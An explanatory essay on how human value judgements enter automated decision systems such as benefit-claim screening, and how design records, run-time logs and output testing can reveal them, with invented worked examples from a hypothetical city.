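# Record-keeping and output testing as ways to reveal human value judgements in automated decision systems

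## Where people's value judgements enter an automated decision

An automated decision system is software that makes a decision about a person, or produces a score or recommendation that the decision is based on. Employers use these systems to sort job applications, lenders to grant or refuse credit, and public agencies to work out who gets a benefit and which claims need further review. The developer (called the "provider" in European Union law) builds the system and the deployer uses it to make decisions about people, though sometimes one organisation does both.

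Much of what goes into an automated decision system is a matter of fact or competent engineering, but some of it is value judgement. A value judgement is a choice that facts alone do not settle, because it ranks one interest, person or kind of error above another. For example, a benefits office may have to choose whether it is worse to miss a false claim or to investigate an honest claimant. More data would show how often each happens, but not which is worse. If nobody makes that choice deliberately, the software still applies one, usually from a default setting or whatever the programmer found easiest.

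People can recover these judgements afterwards from three main sources. A design record is a document, written when someone makes a design choice, that states the choice, the alternatives, the reasons and who decided. A run-time log automatically records what the system received, what it produced and what happened as a result in each case. Output testing means studying the system through its results, either on real cases or on inputs the tester invents.

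The textbook chapter *When is automated decision making legitimate?*, by Solon Barocas, Moritz Hardt and Arvind Narayanan, distinguishes three kinds of automation. Programmers may turn an agency's existing written rules into software, which involves no learning from data. A developer may fit a model to reproduce informal judgements, such as the grades teachers give essays. Or a developer may look for patterns in old data that predict some outcome, such as an unpaid loan, and base decisions on the prediction. Prediction involves the longest chain of choices, so it makes sense to start there.

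### A city that screens benefit claims

Suppose a city screens 10,000 benefit claims for error. A model gives each claim a score, and the system flags 1,200 claims for investigation. It flags 600 of the 6,000 claims from group A and 600 of the 4,000 claims from group B. The groups could be men and women, or citizens and foreign residents.

When groups of unequal size receive equal numbers of flags, there is a disparity, meaning a difference between groups in how often they receive a result. The figures do not show whether group B's claims contain more errors, whether anyone intended the difference, or which choice produced it. That choice could have been made at any of at least six points.

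| Step | What someone at the city or its supplier has to decide | Who usually decides |
|---|---|---|
| Past cases | Whether to learn from all old claims or only from those that caseworkers chose to investigate | Developer, often using the deployer's records |
| Target outcome | Whether "error" means any wrong payment, a large overpayment or suspected fraud | Developer, or the deployer if it commissions the model |
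| Candidate inputs | Whether the model may use address, household size or late paperwork | Developer |
| Training | How heavily a missed error counts against a false alarm, and which trained model to keep | Developer |
| Threshold | How high a score must be before the city investigates | Deployer, often starting from the developer's default |
| Human review | What the investigator sees, and whether he or she may overrule the score | Deployer |

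### From past cases to a decision

The developer begins with a file of past cases with known outcomes, and it matters a great deal whose cases they are. *Supervising Automated Decisions* (2023), a book chapter on the law of statistical tools, gives the example of warfarin, a drug against blood clots that doctors often prescribe with the help of a dosing algorithm. In most of the studies behind those algorithms, more than 95 per cent of the patients had white European ancestry, and the algorithms assign black patients doses that are too low. Somebody decided that the available studies were good enough for everyone, perhaps without meaning to neglect black patients. The city runs a similar risk if it learns only from claims that caseworkers investigated. If caseworkers had looked harder at group B in earlier years, the file would contain more discovered errors from that group, whatever the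 true rates were.

The next choice is the target outcome, the measurable quantity that the developer trains the model to predict. It stands in for what the deployer wants, which is often vaguer. *Digital Decisions*, by the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), gives a hiring example. An employer might define success as saving money. Staff turnover costs money, so the employer defines a good hire as someone who stays a long time, and the model is trained to predict length of service. Each step is reasonable, but an employer who had defined success as a diverse workforce would have got a different model from the same applicants.

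Call screeners in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, have used a predictive model since August 2016 to help them respond to reports of suspected child abuse or neglect, according to the county's *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* page. *AI Mismatches* (2025) describes the model as estimating the likelihood that a child will enter foster care within two years. Because placement in care depends partly on officials' decisions, it differs from maltreatment, and the model predicts the behaviour of officials as well as parents. *The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services* (2026) summarises a line of research which consistently found that child welfare algorithms focus on families' deficits, by predicting the risk of maltreatment, and overlook their strengths.

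A bad target can reflect an organisation's values rather than a technical mistake. In *When is automated decision making legitimate?*, Barocas and his co-authors discuss an algorithm that a healthcare system used to choose patients for extra care. Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues found that it underestimated how much black patients would benefit. The developers had used healthcare costs as the target, and black patients cost less than equally sick patients of other races. The usual explanation is that the developers wanted to measure need and picked a poor proxy. But Barocas and his co-authors point out that the healthcare system may simply have wanted to cut costs, in which case the problem was its goal. The scores would be the same under either explanation, so telling them apart requires evidence of what people intended.

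Having to name a target has an advantage, because officials' reasons can be hard to recover when they write priority rules by discussion. The same chapter reports work by Rebecca Johnson and Simone Zhang, who found housing authorities that ranked veterans above households with especially heavy rents, seldom with an explicit reason. To use a model, the authorities would have had to name what they were trying to predict. Jon Kleinberg and co-authors argue that, for related reasons, algorithms can make discrimination easier to prove. The drawback is that people's needs, what they deserve and whether they should get a second chance must all fit into one number or be left out.

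The developer must also choose the candidate inputs, which are the facts about each case that the training procedure may consider. If people who live near their workplace stay longer in their jobs, a hiring model could predict better by using distance from work, but it could also turn away people from rural areas. CDT reports that the analytics company Evolv left distance out of its hiring model because it feared a discriminatory effect. Other developers have made the opposite choice. COMPAS, a set of tools that American courts use to estimate the risk of reoffending, draws on defendants' answers about their school grades and how hard they find it to get a job above the minimum wage. Its owner, Equivant, notes that these answers correlate strongly with poverty.

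People make value judgements even during training, where they are least obvious. Software adjusts the numerical weights on inputs such as household size until the model's predictions match past outcomes as closely as possible, but people choose how to measure closeness. A measure that counts a missed overpayment and a false alarm as equally bad embodies a view about claimants. People also choose among the finished models, which may have similar accuracy but flag different families. In *The Devil is in the Details*, the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) audited the Allegheny tool on the premise that design choices like these can function as policy decisions. In a companion article for general readers, the ACLU counts even the choice of one model over another as policy.

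A score has no effect until someone sets a threshold, the score at which the system's treatment of a person changes. Our city flags 1,200 claims. A lower threshold would catch more errors but put more correct claimants through an investigation. In practice, the number of available investigators may determine the threshold, which makes it a budget decision. Thresholds can also be advisory. In Allegheny County, call workers decide whether to investigate, but according to *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), the county wrote guidelines that strongly encourage an investigation in the highest-scoring cases.

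The last place value judgements enter is human review, where people decide what to use the score for. The deployer's purpose may differ from the developer's. The Opioid Risk Tool, a ten-item questionnaire from 2005, estimates a patient's risk of misusing opioid painkillers. Its author wanted doctors to watch high-scoring patients more carefully during treatment. Some doctors instead use the same questionnaire to refuse or withdraw treatment. Their decision has severe effects on patients in chronic pain, particularly women, because a history of childhood sexual abuse raises only women's scores.

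Courts have placed a lot of trust in human review. When Eric Loomis challenged a six-year prison sentence that rested partly on COMPAS scores, the Supreme Court of Wisconsin accepted the scores because they had not been the determinative factor and the judge was free to disagree with them. *Supervising Automated Decisions* objects that a judge who cannot see the reasons for a prediction cannot know how much weight it deserves. This seems right, since a judge who sees only a number has little basis for disagreeing with it.

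### Systems built on language models

Some deployers don't train their own model. They buy access to a language model, a program that has learned from very large amounts of text to answer written instructions in writing, and have it read and score each application. People's value judgements still enter the decision through the instructions they write for the model.

If the city did this, someone would write instructions, perhaps telling the model to look for claims that seem inconsistent. Someone would also write a scoring rubric, with, say, two points for a missing document and three for an unexplained cash deposit. "Inconsistent" would replace the target outcome, and a claimant with irregular shifts and three employers may look inconsistent while reporting all their income. The points would replace the trained weights, except that a person would choose them directly. Someone would also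 choose the model. Its developer would already have shaped how it reads an ambiguous letter through training, and another company's model might rank the same claims differently under the same rubric.

The deployer often writes the instructions and the rubric, but it may also buy them as part of a finished product. Cobbe, Veale and Singh (2023), in *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains*, mention exam-monitoring software for universities that repackages Amazon's facial recognition, and copywriting software that repackages a text model from OpenAI. With language models, each organisation in the chain can add its own system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the model receives before the user's text. *Position is Power* (2025) notes that deployers are often unaware of prompts that others have added. If the model then starts to disfavour some group, such a deployer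 cannot tell whether the cause is its own prompt, someone else's, or the combination.

### Secrecy, complexity and split knowledge

People call a system a "black box" for at least three reasons, and a solution to one may not help with the others.

The simplest reason is secrecy. Equivant treats the COMPAS software as a trade secret, so Loomis could see his own answers and his scores, but not how the company calculated the scores from those answers. This secrecy is a legal and commercial arrangement that a court or legislature can end.

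A complex system would still be hard to understand if its details were disclosed. A large trained model consists mostly of numbers produced by a fitting procedure, and a person who reads them one by one learns very little about why a particular claim scored high. Output testing has an advantage here because it needs only black-box access, meaning that the tester can submit inputs and see outputs without the code, the parameters or the training data.

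The third reason is that no single party knows enough. Cobbe and colleagues describe supply chains in which different organisations produce, deploy and use a system, each with a limited view of the others. They use the term "accountability horizon" because an organisation may know little about others even one or two steps away. Sharma and Molamohammadi (2026), in *How Supply Chain Dependencies Complicate Bias Measurement and Accountability Attribution*, describe the effects in hiring. Employers choose the vendor and configure the product, but often receive only high-level summaries of how it works. Vendors design the algorithms but see little of how they perform at each employer. A program that extracts facts from CVs may show no bias by itself and still contribute to discrimination once an employer combines it with a particular ranking algorithm and cut-off. Sharma and Molamohammadi argue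 that even with full cooperation, no single party could see enough to audit the whole system. They base this on a review of literature and statutes, not on an attempted audit, so it may be too pessimistic, but it is hard to deny that each party's view is limited. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) points out that the law consequently expects the regulated user to manage risks that others built in and that the user may not know about.

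Suppose the city's auditors overcome the secrecy and obtain all the code. They find a line in the training script that names the target and a line in another file that sets the threshold. It is useful to know what the choices were, but the auditors still don't know who made them, what the alternatives were, or whether a manager asked for this target or a programmer took the only column that had no gaps. A version history might identify the person who typed the line, but that person may have been following instructions from a meeting at another company. The auditors will also learn little from the code about choices that left no trace in it, such as the decision to stop looking for better data.

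Code is more informative when it contains rules that people wrote by hand, because an auditor can compare the program with the statute and see where they differ. The first detailed work on the problem dealt with such code, and even there, reading the code did not answer every question.

### Citron's "Technological Due Process"

*Technological Due Process*, a 2008 paper by the law professor Danielle Citron, examined software that American agencies had begun to use for welfare benefits, child support and airport security. Its main example was the Colorado Benefits Management System, in which programmers embedded more than 900 incorrect rules between September 2004 and April 2007. One rule denied Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes, to patients with breast or cervical cancer based on income and asset limits that no law authorised. Another denied it to pregnant women,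 against federal law. The system made hundreds of thousands of wrong decisions, which caseworkers reviewed and finalised. Citron attributes their approval largely to automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's answer instead of checking it.

Programmers can change the law, mostly without meaning to, because programming languages have a smaller vocabulary than statutes and programmers seldom know benefits policy. Federal rules limited unemployed adults without children to three months of food stamps, with six exceptions that referred to further exceptions, and a programmer could easily be tempted to code the three-month limit and leave out the exceptions. In 2005, Florida's online application for public assistance had no option for a relative applying on a child's behalf. State law entitled such relatives to apply, but the form was the only way to do so, and caseworkers could not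 override it. Citron argues that such choices amount to new policy, which agencies would normally have to announce and open to public comment.

The Colorado system required caseworkers to enter whether a homeless person seeking food stamps was a "beggar", though neither federal nor state policy called for this. Citron filed a freedom of information request for the system's decision tables and any accompanying notes, but received only lists of corrections to the tables. The programmers had apparently kept no notes of their reasoning, so she could not establish whether the question came from them or from officials.

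Citron's remedies were mainly procedural. She proposed that systems generate audit trails recording the facts and rules behind every small decision in a case, and who entered the facts. The designers of the Colorado system and its Texas counterpart could have built such trails but chose not to, so caseworkers could not check individual cases for errors. She also proposed that independent policy experts write hypothetical cases, both ordinary and unusual, with correct results. Agencies would run these tests before launch, during implementation and after every policy change. Colorado had launched its system statewide after a twenty-day pilot in a few counties. In a 2007 audit, the Texas system got four of six food stamp test cases wrong. Citron also wanted vendors to publish their source code and hearing officers to explain in detail how far they had relied on the computer. She conceded that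 audit trails and tests cost money to set up, but said they cost little to run afterwards.

Much of this applies to today's systems, but not all of it. The Colorado programmers were coding statutes, so a tester could look up the right answer. No statute contains the correct risk score for a benefit claim, so testers have to compare a predictive model's results with something else. An audit trail is also less informative when the "rule" behind a score is a large set of fitted weights. In the matter of the beggars, even a perfect audit trail would have shown only what the caseworker entered and what the system did with it in each case, not who put the question on the screen. Finding that out requires a record made during design, so later work on "reviewability" recommends keeping records of how people built a system as well as what it did.

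## Writing down design choices when they are made

The idea of reviewability comes from *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making* (Cobbe, Lee and Singh, 2021), which borrowed it from English administrative law, the rules that courts apply to decisions by public bodies. An English judge who reviews an official's decision mostly asks how the official reached it, for instance whether he or she considered everything relevant and ignored everything irrelevant, rather than whether it was the right decision. A court could ask the same about an automated decision without understanding the model's workings, if it could see how people chose the inputs and the training data.

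Cobbe and colleagues divide the process into twelve steps across four stages. Commissioning covers defining the problem, assessing the likely impact and procurement. Model building covers collecting data, preparing it, training and testing. Decision-making covers deployment, use and consequences, and investigation covers audit and disclosure. Earlier breakdowns concentrated on the model and tended to leave out procurement and impact assessment, so they missed much of the period when somebody decides that the city needs a model. Cobbe and colleagues want records from that period too, including board minutes and consultants' reports.

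### Which choices to record, and how

They don't prescribe a format, and they warn against recording everything, because reviewers then have too much to sift and the records become a privacy risk. A workable rule for the city is to write an entry whenever two competent people who agreed on the facts could still choose differently, and the difference would change who gets flagged. Under this rule, the choice of file format needs no entry, but the target outcome does, as do the city's choices at the other five steps, from past cases to human review. Leaving a default setting alone also counts as a choice if another setting would have flagged different people.

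The person who proposes the choice, usually a developer, should write the entry, since they know what the other options were. Someone with authority at the deployer should then approve it. Cobbe and colleagues ask for documented approval by managers throughout model building, because developers make decisions at that stage whose implications managers may not see. If a supplier builds the model, the city's contract should require the supplier to write the entries and hand them over.

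The city should record each choice before anyone does work that depends on it, so it should write the entry on the target before training begins. If the city later changes its mind, it should write a new entry and keep the old one.

Besides the usual contents of a design record, each entry should state the expected effect on different groups and a date for review. Recording the rejected alternatives and the expected effects takes the most work but is worthwhile. A reason for choosing one target only makes sense in comparison with another, and testers can later compare their results with the predicted effects on each group.

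Here is a complete entry for the city's target outcome, with invented figures.

| Field | Entry 2: target outcome |
|---|---|
| Date | 3 March 2026. Training starts on 10 March. |
| Choice | The model will predict whether a claim leads to any payment correction, up or down. |
| Alternatives rejected | (a) Confirmed fraud. (b) An overpayment above €1,000. |
| Reasons | We want correct payments, and underpaid claimants matter too. Our 20,000 reviewed claims include 2,400 corrections but only 120 confirmed frauds, which is too few to learn from. Fraud also requires proof of intent, which we seldom pursue for small sums. The size of an overpayment depends partly on how long we took to notice it. |
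| What we give up | The model will treat an honest slip, or our own mistake, like a lie. More honest people will face an investigation. |
| Expected effect on groups | Corrections followed 10% of group A's reviewed claims (1,200 of 12,000) and 15% of group B's (1,200 of 8,000). We expect flags in similar proportions. Confirmed fraud stood at 0.6% in both groups, so (a) would probably have flagged them about equally. Caseworkers chose which claims to review, so the gap may partly reflect where they looked (see entry 1). |
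| Disagreement | Our welfare rights adviser preferred (a) because of the effect on group B. |
| Proposed by | The supplier's lead developer |
| Approved by | The head of benefits |
| Review | 1 September 2026, or sooner if we flag more than 18% of group B's claims. |

The city later flagged 10 per cent of group A's claims and 15 per cent of group B's. Entry 2 shows that officials expected roughly this difference and accepted it, though it doesn't prove that the target caused the difference.

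An official in a hurry might have written "Target: payment correction. Reason: best available data." That would have been true, but it would have given only the technical reason, which was the shortage of fraud cases in the file. It would have hidden the value judgement that more accurate payments justify investigating additional honest people. A claimant can only argue with that judgement if somebody writes it down.

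### Kroll on assumptions and traceability

The general argument for such entries is older than reviewability. In *The fallacy of inscrutability*, Kroll (2018) argued that no system is wholly inscrutable, because somebody always decided that it was good enough for its job. Outsiders can examine that decision even if nobody can follow the model's arithmetic. Kroll therefore wanted policy to focus less on explaining each output and more on revealing the "assumptions, choices, and adequacy determinations associated with a system".

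He lists questions that a demand for transparency should cover. Who set the requirements, and how? Which alternatives did they consider, and why did they reject them? Would every alternative have led to a bad outcome, or only some? The last question is especially useful, and entry 2 contains a tentative answer for the city: predicting confirmed fraud would probably have avoided most of the gap between the groups.

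Kroll also criticises popular "agile" methods of building software, in which a team releases an early version and improves it in short cycles. This is quick, but it gives the team little incentive to think deeply about the consequences of its requirements. Iterative methods in general also leave few fixed points at which anyone reviews the goals. Requiring the team to write an entry before it starts training would create such a point.

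Kroll overstates how often information about the design process exists. He writes that it almost always does, and that the people who need it generally can't get it. But the programmers of the Colorado benefits system apparently kept no notes, and Kroll concedes that poorly documented development is remarkably common. His argument is stronger as a demand that organisations create records than as a description of what they already have.

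In *Outlining Traceability* (2021), Kroll calls this demand traceability, which requires establishing how a system worked, how people created it and for what purpose. Records of how the system was built have to connect to records of how it operated. In the city, an auditor should be able to start from one flagged claim, find the version of the model that scored it, and then find entry 2. Reviewability helps an organisation decide what to write down at each step, whereas traceability is mostly about the links between those records.

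### The value register in IEEE 7000

Entry 2 starts from a technical choice and works back to the values behind it. A team following IEEE 7000 instead identifies the values at stake first, then derives the technical requirements from them. The engineering association IEEE approved the standard in 2021, and ISO/IEC/IEEE (2022) reissued it as an international standard.

Spiekermann and Winkler (2022), in *Value-based Engineering with IEEE 7000TM*, describe the steps. The team and a wide group of affected people answer three questions, each taken from a school of moral philosophy. Which values would the system help or harm if many people used it? How would it affect people's characters in the long run? Which principles do the team members consider important enough to preserve? The team groups the answers under core values, which executives and representatives of the affected people then rank.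 Next, the team turns each value into a requirement, preferably with a testable threshold. It asks what could stop the system from meeting the requirement and designs a control against each threat. A document called the Value Register records all of this, with numbers linking each control to the value it protects.

Suppose the city had done this. One core value might be fairness to claimants, and one aspect of it might be that nobody should be investigated over a trivial slip. The requirement could be that at least half of all investigations uncover an error of more than €50. The obvious threat to this requirement is the target outcome, which counts a correction of €2 the same as one of €2,000. As a control, the developers could count only corrections above €50. An auditor who later found the line of code that ignores small corrections could follow the numbers back to the reason for it. The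 exercise would also have exposed a weakness in entry 2, whose author considered the size of a correction only as grounds for rejecting an alternative.

A register can also show that a system helps one group while harming another. The *Value Registers* page in the documentation for Context Mapper, a modelling tool, has an example in which same-day delivery gives customers more freedom but harms drivers' work-life balance. The mitigation in the example is to hire more drivers.

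The evidence that the method works comes largely from people who helped to create it. Spiekermann was vice-chair of the group that wrote the standard, and Winkler was a member. They report that students at their university in Vienna analysed a system for tracking elderly customers in a fashion shop. One group had read a list of common values and named privacy as the most important ethical challenge. Another group skipped the list, visited the shop and talked to the customers, who cared most about getting help quickly. This is an anecdote, but it is a good reason to talk to claimants before filling in a register. They also report a less flattering case at a telemedicine company, where the exercise began after management had fixed the purpose of the business and managers were then less willing to change it.

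### What datasheets and model cards leave out

Many developers already document their work with datasheets and model cards. As Cobbe and colleagues summarise them, a datasheet covers a dataset's motivation, composition, collection, cleaning and labelling, uses, distribution and maintenance. A model card covers a trained model's details and intended use, the relevant groups and conditions, performance measures, the data used for training and evaluation, the results, ethical considerations and caveats. (The technical documentation that the EU AI Act requires for high-risk systems is a separate document with its own prescribed contents.)

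Documents like model cards help someone decide whether to buy or reuse a model, but they describe the finished product. A model card for the city's system could accurately report that it predicts payment corrections and how well it does so for each group. The standard headings don't cover the fact that the city considered predicting confirmed fraud, that its welfare rights adviser preferred that option, and that the head of benefits decided against it. Cobbe and colleagues note that the options people dismissed and the training methods they tried and discarded are often relevant to a review.

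*Record Sufficiency* (Brandes, 2026) identifies the architecture decision record as the closest format that practitioners already use. Software teams write these short documents to record a significant decision, its context and its consequences, and they keep superseded records instead of deleting them. A team with this habit could produce something like entry 2 by adding fields for the approver and the effect on groups.

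### Why the date matters

If a newspaper reported that the city investigates group B more often, officials could write entry 2 the following week, and it might be accurate. But by then they would know which reasons sounded best, and a reader could not tell whether the entry gave their original reasons or ones they chose after the report.

American courts have long judged an agency's action on the grounds the agency gave when it acted. Brandes quotes a 2020 decision in which the Supreme Court treated reasons supplied afterwards as suspect, calling them "post hoc rationalization". The Court held that an agency may later elaborate on its original reasons but may not add new ones. It said this rule makes agencies more accountable and spares the people who sue them from having to respond to changing reasons.

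EU institutions must state their reasons clearly, and the Court of Justice treats a missing or inadequate statement as a defect even if the decision was lawful in substance. English law has no general duty to give reasons, as Cobbe and colleagues point out, but withholding them for a consequential decision can be unlawful.

The American rule applies to the actions of government agencies, so it does not oblige a software company to write down why it chose a target. Brandes says the case law motivates this way of keeping records but does not require it. The reasoning still applies to companies, because one that explains its design only after a complaint can improve the story, just as an agency can if it explains itself only in court.

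### What makes a record good enough

Brandes, an independent researcher in Germany, asks what a record of a decision must contain to be useful to someone who wasn't there. The paper covers single decisions on matters open to dispute, such as accepting a contested label for an item in a dataset. Brandes calls a record sufficient if it is true and if, together with any sources it refers to, it tells an outsider enough to explain the decision, judge how far to rely on it, work through it again (or see why that is impossible), and challenge it. Brandes derives ten questions from these uses that a record should answer, including who decided, under which rule, and why the matter wasn't already settled.

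Choosing a target outcome is a different kind of decision, but the questions still make a good checklist. Entry 2 answers most of them fairly well, but it doesn't say what the decision does *not* establish. "Likely payment correction" can easily turn into "probable cheat" by the time a flag reaches an investigator, so the entry should have stated that a flag is not evidence of dishonesty. It also doesn't say where to send objections.

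Brandes separates four properties that are easy to confuse.

| Property | What it would mean for entry 2 | How to establish it |
|---|---|---|
| Conformance | Every field has something in it, and the dates are consistent | Software can check |
| Adequacy | The reasons are specific enough to examine and dispute | Someone has to read it |
| Fidelity | The head of benefits really did approve this target, on that date and for those reasons | Evidence from outside the record |
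| Merits | It was a good target | Debate about the decision itself |

A record of a design choice is sufficient if it is specific and accurate. The choice itself need not be good, because such a record of a bad decision allows a reviewer to find the mistake.

To show how little software can check, Brandes wrote three sample records and made 164 copies of them, each with a single fault. A schema (a formal description of the fields a record must have) rejected all 51 copies that lacked a required section. It accepted the other 113, which had blank answers, missing specialist fields or parts that contradicted each other. It even accepted a record in which all 19 answer fields were empty. Three further checks were bound to catch the remaining faults, and did, because Brandes had designed the checks and the faults together. The proportions don't indicate how many faults such software would catch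 in real records.

Two other invented records passed every software check. In one, Brandes falsified the account of the disputed label by changing a dissenting vote to agreement. The record contains no sign of this, so an investigator would have to compare it with the labelling platform's log. The other record truthfully describes a mistake. The deciding system applied a rule about clinical trials to a change made before enrolment began, although the rule covered only changes made afterwards. A reader who checks the stated rule against the listed dates will notice the error.

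Brandes also looked at real records. The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to give reasons when they restrict content, and the platforms submit these to a public database. Its fields fully answer four of the ten questions and partly answer two more. Brandes drew 25 statements from 25 platforms. In 18 of them, no free text explained why the item broke the rule, although the form has a field for that. Under a stricter reading, the number was 24. One platform had entered "VIDE", French for "empty", in the required field for the facts of the case. Another explained that it didn't know when the content had been posted, so it had entered the date of its own decision to make the form upload.

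The study has serious limits. A single author wrote the schema, the sample records, the faults and the checks, and nobody has tested whether people review decisions better when they have a sufficient record. A language model graded the 25 real statements and Brandes checked its grades, but no second person coded them independently. The database holds more than 4.7 billion statements, and 23 of the 25 came from a single day. The result of 18 out of 25 is therefore a weak estimate. The argument about fidelity doesn't depend on the sample, because software that reads only the record can't distinguish a true record from a false one with the same form.

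### How record-keeping goes wrong

At least one survey has examined whether people falsify records in practice. For *Accountability Capture*, Chappidi, Cobbe and colleagues (2025) recruited 400 professionals with software experience through the online platform Prolific, screened them for experience of working with or managing algorithmic systems, and gave the full survey to 100 of them, from 21 countries. "Capture" is a term from the 1990s for reorganising work so that computers can track it. The paper argues that demands for accountability have a similar effect, because people rearrange their work to produce the records that an overseer wants.

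Of the 100 respondents, 58 agreed that record-keeping had changed their organisation, and 50 of those considered the changes positive. Twenty-two said employees had changed their behaviour, often by becoming more careful. But 23 said employees had tried to resist or evade the record-keeping. One described "people performing mass changes to information" so that it met their performance targets, then changing it back after the audit.

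That is one person's account, and the survey can't show how common the practice is. Respondents reported on their own workplaces, most had no more than five years' experience, and the 23 per cent figure is a share of an online panel, not of companies. The survey also covered records of every kind, including customer data and usage logs, so it is only indirect evidence about design records. Still, checking for complete fields would not catch the failure described in the account, since the altered data was presumably complete on the day of the audit.

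The survey also suggests why people resist. Forty-seven per cent of respondents said that their organisation used records to monitor or improve staff performance, and one wrote of an "Orwellian feeling". A developer who expects an entry to come up at the next appraisal will write a cautious one. The candid parts of entry 2, such as the admission that a larger number of honest people will face an investigation, would be the first to disappear. The city could help by promising not to use design records in appraisals, and Chappidi and colleagues suggest similar policies for employee records in general. The larger incentive for caution would remain, because a frank entry can embarrass the city in court.

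### What an inspector can check

An inspector can check entry 2 against other evidence. The file of past claims should contain 2,400 corrections and 120 confirmed frauds, split between the groups as the entry states. The training script should use payment corrections as the target. The head of benefits should have held that post on 3 March and had the authority to approve the entry. If nobody can produce any trace of the review that was due on 1 September, the inspector has reason to doubt that the city takes its records seriously.

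The best evidence comes from records that the city doesn't control. The supplier's emails and version history may show when training began and whether anyone mentioned confirmed fraud before then. Tamper-evident storage can show that nobody has altered the entry since it was filed, but not that the entry was true.

The order of events is particularly easy to check. Azarang (2026), in *From Traceability to Justifiability*, studies what happens when an organisation moves an AI system from testing into use. He separates three questions: where a thing came from (provenance), how things relate to each other (traceability), and whether the evidence available at the time justified the move (justifiability). Only the third can lead to a refusal. One of his conditions is that the evidence comes before the approval, which an inspector can establish by comparing dates. If the head of benefits signed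 off the model on Monday and the developers tested it for group differences on Wednesday, the approval can't have rested on the test. A correct order proves much less, because an approver can receive the evidence first and still sign without reading it. Azarang accepts that his check doesn't detect this.

The inspector also needs to know that the approved system is the one in use. This is harder to confirm for systems built on language models, because changing the instructions can alter the results while the rest of the software stays the same. Azarang examined the documentation of 47 platforms for releasing software and AI systems and found none that by default records a fingerprint computed from the whole combination of model version, instructions, tools and settings. Sixteen of the 27 platforms for serving models and agents did assign fixed version numbers, but people and programs usually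 refer to a version by a label that someone can move to another version. In one organisation he studied, the release name had been wrong for twelve releases in a row. If the city used such a platform, it could approve one set of instructions and run another without anyone noticing. It should therefore store the full text of the approved instructions with the entry, so that an inspector can compare them with those the system received.

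## Logging what the system does in use

Entry 2 shows what the city approved in March. To find out what happened to a particular claimant in May, an investigator needs a run-time log. Cobbe and colleagues consider it essential that this log records what happens in practice, because practice often differs from the manual. They suggest logging the model's inputs and outputs, what users saw on screen, times, software versions and any manual steps. They would also record what happened after the decision, including how the organisation communicated it and what else it led to.

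### Replaying one decision

Here is a log entry for one claim, again with invented figures.

| Field | Log entry for claim 4417 |
|---|---|
| Scored at | 12 May 2026, 10:42:07 |
| Inputs as received | Changes of income in the past year: 3. People in household: 4. Late paperwork: yes. |
| Model and configuration | Model 1.2, configuration 7 |
| Score | 0.35 |
| Threshold in force | 0.32, set by user M14 on 4 May 2026 |
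| Output | Flag for investigation |
| Shown to reviewer | The words "suspected fraud", without the score |
| Reviewer's action | Reviewer R07 opened the claim at 14:03:10 and confirmed the flag at 14:03:19. No reason given. |
| Final result | Investigation closed on 9 June 2026. No correction. Payment suspended for 28 days. |

Suppose model 1.2 is simple enough to run by hand. It starts every claim at 0.05, then adds 0.04 for each change of income, 0.02 for each person in the household and 0.10 for late paperwork. The investigator puts in the logged inputs:

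0.05 + (3 × 0.04) + (4 × 0.02) + 0.10 = 0.35

This matches the logged score and is above 0.32, so the system should have flagged the claim, and it did. A real model may have millions of weights, but a computer can repeat the calculation in the same way, and the investigator doesn't need to understand the weights.

The replay must use the inputs as the system received them. Suppose the tax office later discovers that it reported one change of income three times, and corrects the claimant's file. The corrected file gives a score of 0.27, which is below the threshold. An investigator who had only the corrected file would think the software had malfunctioned, when it had correctly scored bad data.

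The log entry also shows two departures from the design record. Entry 5 of that record approved a threshold of 0.38, but somebody lowered it to 0.32 eight days before the system scored this claim. Under the approved threshold, the system would not have flagged the claim. The reviewer also saw the words "suspected fraud", although entry 2 had rejected fraud as the target.

If the reviewer's field is empty, an investigator can't tell whether nobody reviewed the claim or the software failed to record the review. Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026) describe this ambiguity in *Auditable Agents* and suggest marking when each phase starts and ends, though they regard the problem as open. The city should at least log "no review" instead of leaving the field blank. Nian, Yuan and colleagues also prove that if a log omits a field that a rule depends on, nobody can tell from the log whether anyone broke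 the rule, however many events it contains. For example, a city that requires a reviewer to approve every investigation can't check compliance from a log that records only scores.

### What logs reveal about the deployer

An official may lower the threshold for investigating claims without updating the design record. If the threshold fell from 0.38 to 0.32 on 4 May, an auditor can use the log to list every claim since then that scored between those values, and see who was investigated because of the change. The log should also cover claims the system didn't flag, so that the auditor can work out what share of each group it flagged and whom an even lower threshold would catch.

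Logs also show what reviewers do with the system's recommendations. In the invented table below, reviewers could dismiss a flag before an investigation began. The city keeps group membership in a separate file and links it to the log for this analysis.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Claims | 6,000 | 4,000 |
| Flags from the system | 600 (10% of claims) | 600 (15% of claims) |
| Flags that reviewers dismissed | 180 (30% of flags) | 60 (10% of flags) |
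| Claims investigated | 420 (7% of claims) | 540 (13.5% of claims) |
| Median time on a review | 95 seconds | 20 seconds |

The system flagged group B's claims one and a half times as often as group A's. After human review, the city investigated group B's claims almost twice as often as group A's. An auditor who studied only the model would have missed that the reviewers widened the gap, and could not have predicted it from entry 2.

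The table doesn't prove that any reviewer treated the groups differently. Suppose one lenient reviewer dismisses 40 per cent of all flags, whichever group they concern, and the others dismiss none. If the lenient reviewer received 450 of group A's flags and 150 of group B's, the dismissals would come to exactly 180 and 60. The log needs to identify the reviewer so that the city can spot this pattern and examine how it assigns claims. Group A's flags may also have had an obvious innocent explanation more often. The city could test this by giving a sample of both groups' flags to a second reviewer who doesn't know the group or the first decision.

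Review times also need careful interpretation, because a reviewer may have read the file on paper beforehand or left the screen open during lunch. Still, nine seconds seems too short to weigh the evidence in claim 4417, and if most reviews were that short, the city could hardly call them a safeguard. A high rate of agreement is weaker evidence that reviews are cursory, since reviewers should often agree with an accurate model. If reviewers instead dismissed nearly every flag, the model would have little influence on who gets investigated, whatever role the design record describes.

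### Following data across several suppliers

The log for claim 4417 accurately records that the city received "3" as the number of income changes, but it can't show why the tax office sent that number. In *Decision Provenance*, Singh, Cobbe and Norval (2019) propose tracking where each piece of data came from, what each organisation did to it, and what followed from the decision. They compare this to tracing goods through a supply chain. For the city, the chain might run from an employer's payroll software to the tax office, the supplier's model, and a contractor that sends out the letters.

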